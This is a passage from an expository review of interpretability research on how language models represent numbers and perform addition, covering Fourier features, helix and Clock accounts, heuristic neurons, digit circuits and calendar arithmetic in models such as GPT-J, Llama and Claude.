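Fu and colleagues list the analysis by Nanda and colleagues among those that inferred modular structure from a Fourier spectrum. That seems unfair, because Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. The warning applies better to studies that only plot a spectrum.

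### What removes the separable code

Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on data disrupted in different ways to find out which features of the text matter, and the spikes appeared every time.

| Change to the training data | Score modulo 10 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 number tokens can interact | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 number tokens can interact | 53.0 |
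| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| No number tokens can interact | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The last change leaves only how common each number is. That is enough to produce spikes but not separable digits, which depend on both the words and the other numbers around a number. With no interaction between numbers, the model still learns a good deal from the words, and when the numbers come from other documents, it still learns something from their order.

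Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a theory of how co-occurrence could produce circles. Suppose that the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur together depends only on their distance around a cycle of length $T$, so that it equals $f(i-j)$. Multiplying this table of frequencies by a wave then gives back the same wave, scaled by a constant:

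$$\sum_j f(i-j)\,e^{2\pi i' k j/T} = \hat f(k)\,e^{2\pi i' k i/T}$$

Here $i'$ is the imaginary unit, $k$ is the frequency and $\hat f(k)$ is the constant. A word-embedding model compresses such a table into a few directions, and Karkada and colleagues prove that those directions are waves because of the symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other groups. If a group's operations leave the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the embeddings consist of entries of the group's irreducible representations. The same matrices appear in networks trained on group multiplication.

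For the theory to explain last digits, the contexts that two numbers share would have to depend on the distance between their last digits, and nobody in these papers measures this directly. Co-occurrence also seems to be only part of the explanation. PPMI and word2vec, two classical methods based on co-occurrence, scored 27.1 and 29.3 modulo 10 on the same text, well below the transformer. However, Karkada and colleagues found that the circle of months remains when they delete every sentence that mentions two months, because other words carry the same information. Similarly, the transformer scored 45.0 without any interaction between numbers.

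Architecture has a larger effect than the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. When Fu and colleagues switched the optimiser from AdamW to Muon, the transformer's score modulo 10 rose from 72.1 to 85.4. Of two recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet rose from 69.7 to 77.8 and Mamba-2 fell from 80.1 to 76.7. The LSTM, trained with AdamW, stayed at chance with either 4 or 12 layers. Adding residual connections, which transformers already have, raised its score to 85 modulo 2 and 39 modulo 10, so recurrence itself did not cause the failure.

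Fu and colleagues also tested eight published models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. All scored nearly perfectly modulo 2, 5 and 10. Modulo 7, all scored at or near chance except DeepSeek-V3, which scored 84.4. Scores modulo 3 ranged from chance in GPT-2 to 99.8 in Llama 3 8B. Larger or newer models therefore learn some properties of numbers that the decimal digits don't show directly.

The separable code may also help a model learn addition. When Fu and colleagues trained the original transformer further on six- and nine-digit addition, it learned faster than the one whose training text had random numbers. But random numbers also remove everything else the text could teach about arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't isolate the code's effect.

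### The tokeniser and the base

Models can also learn the periodic code from addition alone, but whether they do depends on the tokeniser. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. The embeddings developed spikes and nearly perfect scores modulo 2, 5 and 10 with both optimisers. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the scores stayed near chance, and the frequencies varied with the optimiser and the random seed.

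They attribute this to carrying. In 456789 + 123456, the last tokens, 789 and 456, add up to 1,245, but the last token of the answer is 245, so the network has to add modulo 1,000. The other tokens of the answer work the same way, apart from a possible carry of 1. If every sum is below 1,000, the network never has to drop a thousands digit, and the examples are consistent with addition modulo 1,000, modulo 1,111 or with no modulus. In support of this explanation, a model with three-digit tokens learned the periodic code on six-digit addition, while one with six-digit tokens did not.

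The number base determines which remainders probes can read from a model. Models trained on addition in base 10 learned remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes did no better than chance, and the Fourier peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem, because 10 and 15 can each be split into factors with no common divisor above 1, but 16 can't. That can't be the whole reason, because networks trained on arithmetic modulo a prime such as 113 also learn waves, at frequencies that vary from run to run. The base-16 model may therefore have a periodic code that probes for small remainders can't detect.

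## The helix, the Clock and rival accounts of addition in language models

A model that stores numbers on circles still needs a way to add them, for example to get 95 from 36 and 59. In 2024 and 2025, researchers published five accounts of how language models do this. Some concern the same model but describe its method very differently, from a single trigonometric algorithm to a collection of simple rules.

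### Long waves and short waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned the 48-layer GPT-2-XL on problems such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of unseen problems right. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state as if it were the final one. Between layers 20 and 30, the top prediction read out this way was usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer.

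They also applied the unembedding matrix to the output of each attention layer and each MLP. Some outputs raise the logits of all numbers close to the answer, while others raise the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by a given number. For 15 + 93 = 108, for example, the MLP in layer 33 favours even numbers. A Fourier transform of the logits separates these two effects. Waves with long periods give the approximate size of the answer, and waves with short periods, mostly about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, pick out remainders.

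The model needs both long and short waves because, as in modular addition, a long wave barely separates neighbouring numbers and a short one can't separate distant ones. For 36 + 59, the long waves favour numbers around 95, the wave with period 2 favours odd numbers, and the wave with period 5 favours multiples of 5. The nearest other odd multiples of 5 are 85 and 105, so the long waves only have to be accurate to within about 5.

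To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered the outputs of attention layers and MLPs, changing each output as little as possible while removing its effect on the logits at the chosen frequencies. They set the boundary between long and short waves at a period of about 10. The table gives the model's accuracy after filtering.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
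| Long | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| Short | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

The errors also fit the account. Without long waves from the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, but usually had the right last digit. Without short waves from attention, they were off by less than 6.

MLPs and attention divide the work less cleanly than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they conclude that MLPs mainly approximate the answer and attention mainly does modular addition. Removing the short waves from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points, but removing them from the MLPs after they have already been removed from attention lowers it by 51 points, so the MLPs can partly compensate for their removal from attention. The filters also identify only the components that write a wave to the residual stream, so an attention layer could be copying a result that an earlier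 MLP computed.

The periodic code seems to come from pre-training. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy. It had no prominent short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95% from random weights, but 100% when they gave it the pre-trained embeddings and trained only the other layers. The embeddings contain more than waves, so this doesn't prove that the waves made the difference.

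Models without fine-tuning make the kind of errors this account predicts. When GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, added incorrectly, its answer was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, compared with 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But a model that computes each digit separately would also make such errors, so they are consistent with both accounts.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning. The task was to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 problems right. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the residual stream at the token for a number $a$ is approximately

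$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big]$$

The list $B(a)$ contains the number $a$ and its position on each of $k$ circles. The matrix $C$, which is the same for all numbers, assigns each entry a direction in the residual stream. With one circle, the numbers lie on an ordinary helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase. With several, the circles all share the same straight line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the resulting shape a generalised helix.

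The helix uses the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period contributes a sine and a cosine, which together with the linear term give nine entries. Three of these periods stand out in a Fourier transform of GPT-J's states. The transform is somewhat fragile, since the peak at period 2 disappears if the sample has 361 numbers instead of 360, but period 2 also proved useful in causal tests. Period 100 was chosen partly because it was strong and partly because people count in tens.

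To test the helix, they fitted $C$ by linear regression. They then ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, replaced the state at that number's token with the fitted helix state for $a$, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to $a+b$ rose. The table lists the largest rise at any layer.

| What replaces the state | Rise in the correct logit |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own state for $a$ | 8.34 |
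| Helix (nine entries) | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the states vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

The helix does better than even the nine directions that together capture the most variation. To check for overfitting, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to 80% of the numbers and found that it worked on the other 20%, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix's directions from the state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state. In Pythia and Llama, the fits with circles also beat the alternatives in most comparisons.

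GPT-J also stores information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture. When the task was to divide by 5 and round down, multiply by 1.5, or solve $x - a = 0$, the nine directions of greatest variation worked better than the helix.

### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models then add with the Clock. For 36 + 59, it adds the numbers along the line and the angles on every circle:

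| | 36 | 59 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |

With full turns removed, the angles in the last column are the positions of 95 on the four circles. The addition needs no separate carry, because the circle with period 100 represents 36 and 59 each as a whole rather than by their digits. All four circles repeat after 100, so 195 has the same angles as 95 and only the line distinguishes them.

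Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers, which they number from 0 to 27:

1. The tokens for $a$ and $b$ each get a helix. The MLP in layer 0 seems to matter for this, because the helix fits much better after it than before.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for $a+b$.
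4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read the new helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The best evidence for the third step comes from the last position. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the entire state there with a helix for $a+b$, which contains no information about $a$ or $b$ except their sum. At some layers this restored more of the correct answer's logit than the 27 directions of greatest variation did.

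Other interventions support the division into stages. The outputs of the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 increasingly match the helix for $a+b$, and these MLPs affect the answer mostly through later components. From layer 19 on, the MLPs affect the logits more directly. Five of the 20 most important attention heads also act late in the network, copying the helix for $a+b$ to the output. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, they could explain why Zhou and colleagues found short waves in the output of attention even though MLPs may have computed them.

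The account explains much of GPT-J's behaviour. Patching the 20 heads restores 83.9% of the effect of patching all 448, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs restores 95% of the effect of patching all 28. With about 1% of the neurons intact and the rest fixed at their averages, the model still answers 80% of the prompts correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark then replaced the inputs to those neurons with sums of a linear term and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. The model kept roughly three-quarters of the performance it had with the real inputs.

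*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* does not identify the calculation that combines the two helices into one. It suggests that the MLPs may use the angle-addition identities, but it does not isolate the products of sines and cosines in those identities. Those products distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, which also ends with the position of $a+b$ on a circle. The experiments therefore support the claim that GPT-J builds a periodic representation of the sum and uses it to answer, but they don't establish that it uses the Clock algorithm.

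Even this claim is less secure for Llama-3.1-8B. The helix for a single number works well there, but the helix for $a+b$ has a weaker effect at the last position than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama likely uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLPs can multiply two inputs directly.

GPT-J's mistakes fit a periodic code. Of its incorrect numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. If the four circles counted equally, the correct answer to 36 + 59, 95, would score 4, while 85 and 105 would score 3.81 and 94 and 96 would score 1.12. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether failed carries cause the answers that are 10 too low. If they did, these answers should be more common when the last digits of the two numbers add up to 10 or more, but they aren't. The logits slope slightly towards smaller numbers, which would explain why errors of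 −10 are more common than errors of +10.

A model could in principle add using the line alone, without the circles, but this was inaccurate when Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it on GPT-J. They fitted a line to the model's number representations that explained 99.7% of the variance, then added numbers by their positions on it. For answers below 100, this gave the right result less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. They suggest that the circles act as a kind of error correction.

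### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, or heuristics, rather than by following a robust algorithm or simply memorising answers. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and reached the same conclusion for each model.

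They first used activation patching to find a circuit in Llama 3 8B. It consists of most of the MLPs and a few attention heads, which copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. With all other components fixed at their averages, the circuit had a faithfulness of 96%. This score compares the logit of the correct answer with the highest logit, so it differs from accuracy. An answer with 96% of the highest logit would not be the top prediction. Within the middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

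They then plotted when each of these neurons is active. On the prompt 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in layer 24 is active because the answer, 158, is between 150 and 180. Its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to remainders or to the range of one of the two inputs.

In a simplified example, four neurons respond to odd sums, to multiples of 5, to sums from 80 to 100, and to sums from 90 to 110. For 36 + 59 all four are active, and if each adds 1 to the logit of every number that meets its condition, 95 gains 4. No other number gains more than 3, so the four neurons together determine the answer, although none of them does so alone.

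Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of heuristic by hand and used a program to match neurons to them. A neuron matched a heuristic if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the heuristic covers. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation in Llama 3 8B implemented at least one heuristic.

Removing all neurons associated with one type of heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that the heuristic covers, and by less on other prompts. A second test used the numbers in each prompt to predict which neurons the model relies on to answer it. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

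They also examined Pythia at intervals during training, from step 23,000, the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic, to the end at step 143,000. The heuristics accumulated gradually. At every stage, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. They also found no late switch of the kind seen in grokking, although the analysis doesn't cover training before step 23,000.

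The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons raised the logit of the correct answer slightly less on the problems it got wrong. The errors therefore don't seem to come from the bag of rules having too few rules.

### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers traced the 36 + 59 example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. Their method, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, trains a more interpretable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate the MLPs. As with a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder's output is a combination of sparse features. The researchers then graph how these features influence one another and the answer.

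According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude adds two numbers along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, and another computes its last digit exactly. In the graph for 36 + 59, the first path goes from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. The second goes from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 to a feature for that pair of digits, then to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these give 95, the only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5.

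This method needs no carry. Schoolbook addition gets the tens digit right by carrying the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, but here the estimate of the sum's size already takes the units roughly into account.

The feature for 6 and 9 resembles an entry in an addition table, but Claude also uses it outside sums. For example, it is active in a citation where the volume number ends in 6 and the journal's numbering started from a year ending in 9, so the publication year ends in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A rule that works in such different contexts is more general than one might expect of a "heuristic".

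The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When they traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned to describe arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, while training shaped how it adds without any such examples to follow.

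This is good evidence that one shouldn't take the model's description as a report of its mechanism, but it doesn't prove that Claude never carries. Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so a carry could be in the part that the graph leaves out. Anthropic also warns that some of the mechanisms the method finds may be artefacts.

### A circuit for each digit

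In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose that models compute the units, tens and hundreds separately. They looked for neurons whose activation depends on the digits in one position. A neuron for the units, for example, should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, because both require 7 + 1 in the last place. They scored each neuron by how well its activation separates such cases, and grouped the neurons above a threshold into a circuit for each position.

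To test the circuits, they copied one circuit's activations from one prompt to another. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, so copying the units circuit's activations from the second prompt to the first should change the first answer from 578 to 573. The table lists how often such a swap produced exactly the intended answer on addition prompts.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
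| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates use the threshold that worked best for each circuit, so they are probably a little optimistic. Most swaps in the 70B model failed. The effects that did occur were fairly specific, though. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the hundreds circuit raised the probability of the intended answer by 45.6 percentage points, and raised the probability of any other mixture of the two answers by at most about 5 points. Swapping the units circuit was less selective and sometimes changed the tens digit too.

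The circuits are also large. On average, 60.3% of the neurons in an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The two figures measure different things, because Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons that are sensitive to a digit, whether or not they have much effect on the answer.

All these examples avoid carries. For 36 + 59, the units circuit should produce 5 and the tens circuit 8, which gives 85, so another part of the network has to raise the 8 to 9. Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the units circuit passes on the carry. They copied it from 347 + 415 = 762, where the last digits add up to 12, to 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should change to 582 if the circuit transmits the carry, and to 572 if it transmits only the units digit. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of answers like 572 rose much more, so the carry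 seems to come from elsewhere.

This result is also hard to reconcile with the two-pathway account, at least in Llama. If the model combined an estimate of about 578 with a last digit of 2, it should choose 582, which is 4 away, over 572, which is 6 away. Its preference for 572 suggests that Llama represents the tens digit itself, with a sharp boundary between the 570s and the 580s. But the swap may also have changed Llama's estimate, and Claude may work differently.

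Models with one token per digit, such as Gemma 2 9B, only have to produce the next digit of the answer at each step. Baeumel and colleagues found that when such a model produces the first digit, it has a large circuit for that digit, a smaller one for the tens, and none for the units.

### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that is active for odd sums detects one half of a wave with period 2. One that is active for sums ending in 5 detects the peak of a wave with period 10, or equivalently a units digit of 5. So the finding that 91% of important neurons match a heuristic doesn't count against the Clock, because neurons that read the answer helix would often match one too.

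Baeumel and colleagues similarly suggest that heuristics may be fragments of their digit circuits. In a small sample of neurons, they found one for even sums in the units circuit and one for sums from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit, though they describe this evidence as preliminary. Long waves, range heuristics and Claude's estimate of the size all narrow the answer to a range of nearby values.

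The Clock and bag-of-heuristics accounts differ on whether there is a common representation of the sum. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of independent rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe stages, with a helix for $a+b$ in between. Both groups studied GPT-J, so a difference between models can't explain this. On this point the evidence favours stages in GPT-J, because a state that contains only the sum can replace much of the later layers' normal input.

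The bag-of-heuristics account also doesn't explain how a neuron comes to respond to the sum. A neuron can detect that $a+b$ is between 150 and 180 by adding rough estimates of $a$ and $b$. But adding separate terms for $a$ and $b$ can't give the last digit of $a+b$. Some component has to combine the two last digits, and a list of heuristics doesn't identify it. Kantamneni and Tegmark locate this step in the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 but don't explain it. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues isolated in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B are a more specific candidate.

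The accounts disagree more concretely about the carry. The Clock's circle with period 100 includes it automatically, as does a rough estimate of the sum, but separate digit circuits need an additional mechanism. GPT-J's errors don't follow the pattern that failed carries would produce, while the swaps in Llama 3 8B point to separate digits. Nobody ran both tests on the same model, so the two models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark had independent reasons to suspect this. The answer helix had a weaker fit, and some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues plotted for Llama 3 8B look unlike any that Kantamneni and Tegmark had found in GPT-J.

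## One addition mechanism for months, weekdays and pictures of sums

Answering "What month is six months after August?" also requires addition, modulo 12. A language model that represents months on a circle might do this by rotation. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles for months and weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They clustered the features of a sparse autoencoder and examined what each cluster reconstructed on its own. When they moved a model's state along the circle, its answers to calendar questions changed predictably. They concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for modular addition.

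This intervention shows that a model reads the month from the circle, but not how it adds. To add six months to August, it could rotate half a turn to February, or it could convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the second method.

Llama's errors already suggest this. On a circle, going from November to March is no harder than going from January to May. Feucht and colleagues asked about every month with offsets from 1 to 24, numbering January as 1. Llama answered every question correctly if the month and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 55% of the others. For hours of the day, the figures were 100% and 61%. Llama did even worse when explicitly asked for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24.

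### Before and after layer 18

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find causal subspaces for the starting month, the offset and the answer, all at the last token of the prompt. Copying the contents of the starting-month subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. They trained the subspaces separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy just before and just after the MLP in layer 18.

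| Task | Start or first addend, before | Offset or second addend, before | Answer, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The score for the starting month drops by about 80 points after the MLP, so the model appears to combine the two inputs in this MLP. Ordinary addition fits this pattern less closely, because the two addends are already hard to separate before the MLP.

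Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circle of months. They found it at the month's own token across the layers, but at the last token it appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, well after the point where the answer could already be swapped. By itself, this is weak evidence against rotation, because they searched only the five directions in which the activations varied most.

### Swapping sums and months

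A better test is whether the model distinguishes sums of 3 and 15, which both correspond to March. A model that rotates around a circle of 12 need not distinguish them, but one that adds in base 10 must represent them differently until it converts the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues first copied the contents of the causal subspaces from sums to calendar questions. With 6+8= as the source, any question about months should get the answer February. At layer 18, the model gave the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. For months, it did so about as often as it normally answers correctly. It didn't answer "14" to the questions about months.

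Feucht and colleagues then copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt. In more than 60% of cases, the model gave either the predicted sum, here 14, or a number exactly 100 higher. Questions with the same correct month but different sums produced different numbers, which is hard to explain if the model has already reduced the sum modulo 12. The answers that were 100 too high fit a periodic code whose circles all repeat after 100. The researchers suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because these questions never require one.

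The same swap works on many questions that Llama gets wrong. For example, Llama answers "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but the swap reveals the correct sum, 30. This happened in 63% of the interventions that used month questions Llama had answered incorrectly. In these cases the model adds correctly but fails to convert the sum to a month.

The numbers obtained from weekday questions were 4 too high, as though Monday were 5 instead of 1. The steering results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues chose both numberings after seeing the results and have no good explanation for either, so the weekday experiments are weaker evidence than the ones on months.

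### Telling 4 from 14

Several members of the team work at the interpretability company Goodfire, whose *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes layer 18 as solving a separate small addition problem on each circle. For 6 + 8 = 14, the remainders are 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. The number 4 has the same three remainders, but 4 stands for April and 14 for February. The model can only tell 4 from 14 with longer periods or some other code for size.

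| Period | Angle of 4 | Angle of 14 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 288° | 288° | 0° |
| 10 | 144° | 144° | 0° |
| 20 | 72° | 252° | 180° |
| 50 | 28.8° | 100.8° | 72° |
| 100 | 14.4° | 50.4° | 36° |

To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues used their probes for ordinary sums to steer calendar questions. For a target sum $n'$, they set the two coordinates on the circle with period $T$ to

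$$\alpha\, r_T\,\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T}\big)$$

where $r_T$ is the original distance from the centre. With a target of 6, the model should answer June whatever the question. On average, steering did shift probability to the intended answers in all the tasks, although the probes had never seen a calendar question.

However, these results depended on the tenfold scaling ($\alpha = 10$), which is why Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The effect also varied between prompts, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January".

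It is also unclear how much the longer periods matter. Feucht and colleagues steered months on circles with periods up to 50, but report that only periods up to 10 overlap significantly with the causal subspace for months. A model with only those short periods would confuse 4 with 14. Yet when they copied months into sums, they reported answers 100 too high but no similar pattern of answers 10 too high. So the subspace probably contains some information about size, either in weak components with long periods or in another form. The steering experiment can't settle this, since its month targets ranged only from 1 to 12.

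### Twenty-eight shared neurons

The 28 neurons in layer 18 that perform much of ordinary addition also contribute to the calendar tasks. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons for those tasks in the same way and found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these are among the 28. The table shows accuracy for offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active in this MLP | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
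| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution. But without them the model's accuracy is still well above chance, so other parts of the network must also be able to produce some of the correct answers.

The neurons divide into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points to 2, the remainder of 22 modulo 5. The groups for periods 2, 10 and 20 likewise point to the position of 22 on their circles. When Feucht and colleagues set only the two neurons that handle parity to zero, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours.

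These neurons also suggest how the model multiplies, which the helix account did not explain. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. In one period-5 neuron, the first sum is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is active when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product therefore signals a total that also leaves a remainder of 1. About 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs this way on calendar tasks. On ordinary addition problems, both weighted sums respond to both addends in all 28 neurons, so the mechanism is less clear.

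Feucht and colleagues explain the addition but not the conversion of 14 to February, where many of the errors arise. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

### How a network could come to reuse its adder

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) observed reuse develop in a small network. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, where either addend could be a variable defined earlier in the prompt, as in b=17, b+19. The network first learned to add plain numbers. It then learned to look up variables by using attention to find the number assigned to the right letter and copy it to the last position.

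The MLP receives nearly the same vector whether the prompt contains a number or a variable that stands for it. Exoo and colleagues isolated the part of the network that adds, gave it every pair of numbers directly, and got the right answer for 99.94% of them. The input to one neuron they plotted closely matched the sum of two waves, one a function of each number, as in networks trained only on modular addition.

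Reuse also helped the network generalise. Exoo and colleagues removed about 30% of the number pairs from training, including every version with variables, and the network answered 99.4% of these correctly. It scored 99.6% when familiar variables appeared on a side of the sum where it had never seen them.

Llama may have come to use its adder for months in a similar way, by learning to convert them into input for a circuit that already worked. The comparison is limited because the small network just retrieves a number already in the prompt, whereas Llama has to turn August into 8. The detailed analysis also covers only one training run.

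### Sums in text and in pictures

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, asked whether the model Gemma 4 12B represents 52 the same way when given 17 + 35 as text and as a picture. They trained a 22-dimensional causal subspace for each of four conditions (addition and subtraction, in text and in images) at layer 43 of 48. Swaps in these subspaces produced the intended answer 69% to 86% of the time.

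They then used the subspace from one condition in another, on a scale where 0% means no better than a random subspace and 100% means as good as the second condition's own subspace. The average between text and images with the same operation was 53.2%, so text and images share some directions, but far from all. The average between addition and subtraction with the same kind of input was 77.3%.

Next, they fitted a rotation from one subspace to the other, plus a single scaling factor. They mapped the change between two answers this way and applied it in the other condition, which raised recovery to 91.4%. The rotation alone gave 71.8%, and an unrestricted linear map gave only slightly more than the scaled rotation, at 96.3%. A scaled rotation preserves the shape of a set of points, so Gemma seems to arrange numbers in much the same shape in both conditions, but in different directions and at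 a smaller scale for images.

These experiments examine the answer shortly before the model writes it, so they don't show that text and images go through the same adder. The 28 neurons in Llama do show this for sums and months.

Gemma writes answers one digit at a time, so the shared shape could just reflect the next digit. To test this, Juan and colleagues split the subspace into 9 directions aligned with the output weights for digits and 13 that have no direct effect on the digit outputs. The 13 directions still identify the number. After fitting a scaled rotation on other values, Juan and colleagues picked the right one of 20 unseen values 75.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random directions.

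The 13 directions mainly affect the next digit. Juan and colleagues combined the 9 directions from one run with the 13 from another, for example from runs with the answers 52 and 57. The model wrote the second run's answer in 69.2% of cases. They conclude that it computes the whole answer and then writes it out digit by digit. But the answers in their tests have at most two digits, so the model may only be preparing one digit ahead. That would fit the digit circuits Baeumel and colleagues found in such models, which reached only one digit ahead.

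From about layer 35, Gemma's states are also arranged around a circle by the last digit of the answer, but this circle accounts for much less of the causal effect than the one in Llama 3.1 8B. When Juan and colleagues swapped only the 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier features, they recovered 23% of the full effect in Gemma and 84% in Llama. The comparison somewhat favours Llama, because the 11 directions cover more of its 16-direction subspace than of Gemma's 22-direction one. Steering gave a similar result, making the intended number the top prediction 52% of the time in Llama and about 5% of the time, near chance, in Gemma.

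### Training the geometry directly

If Llama's circles are blurred, sharpening them might improve its arithmetic. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using the months task with sums up to 96. The original model got 36.3% of the questions right. They trained a small set of additional weights to move the model's layer 18 representations of the starting month and the offset towards their ideal positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The training signal never included the correct answer. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. Both methods trained only on sums up to 24.

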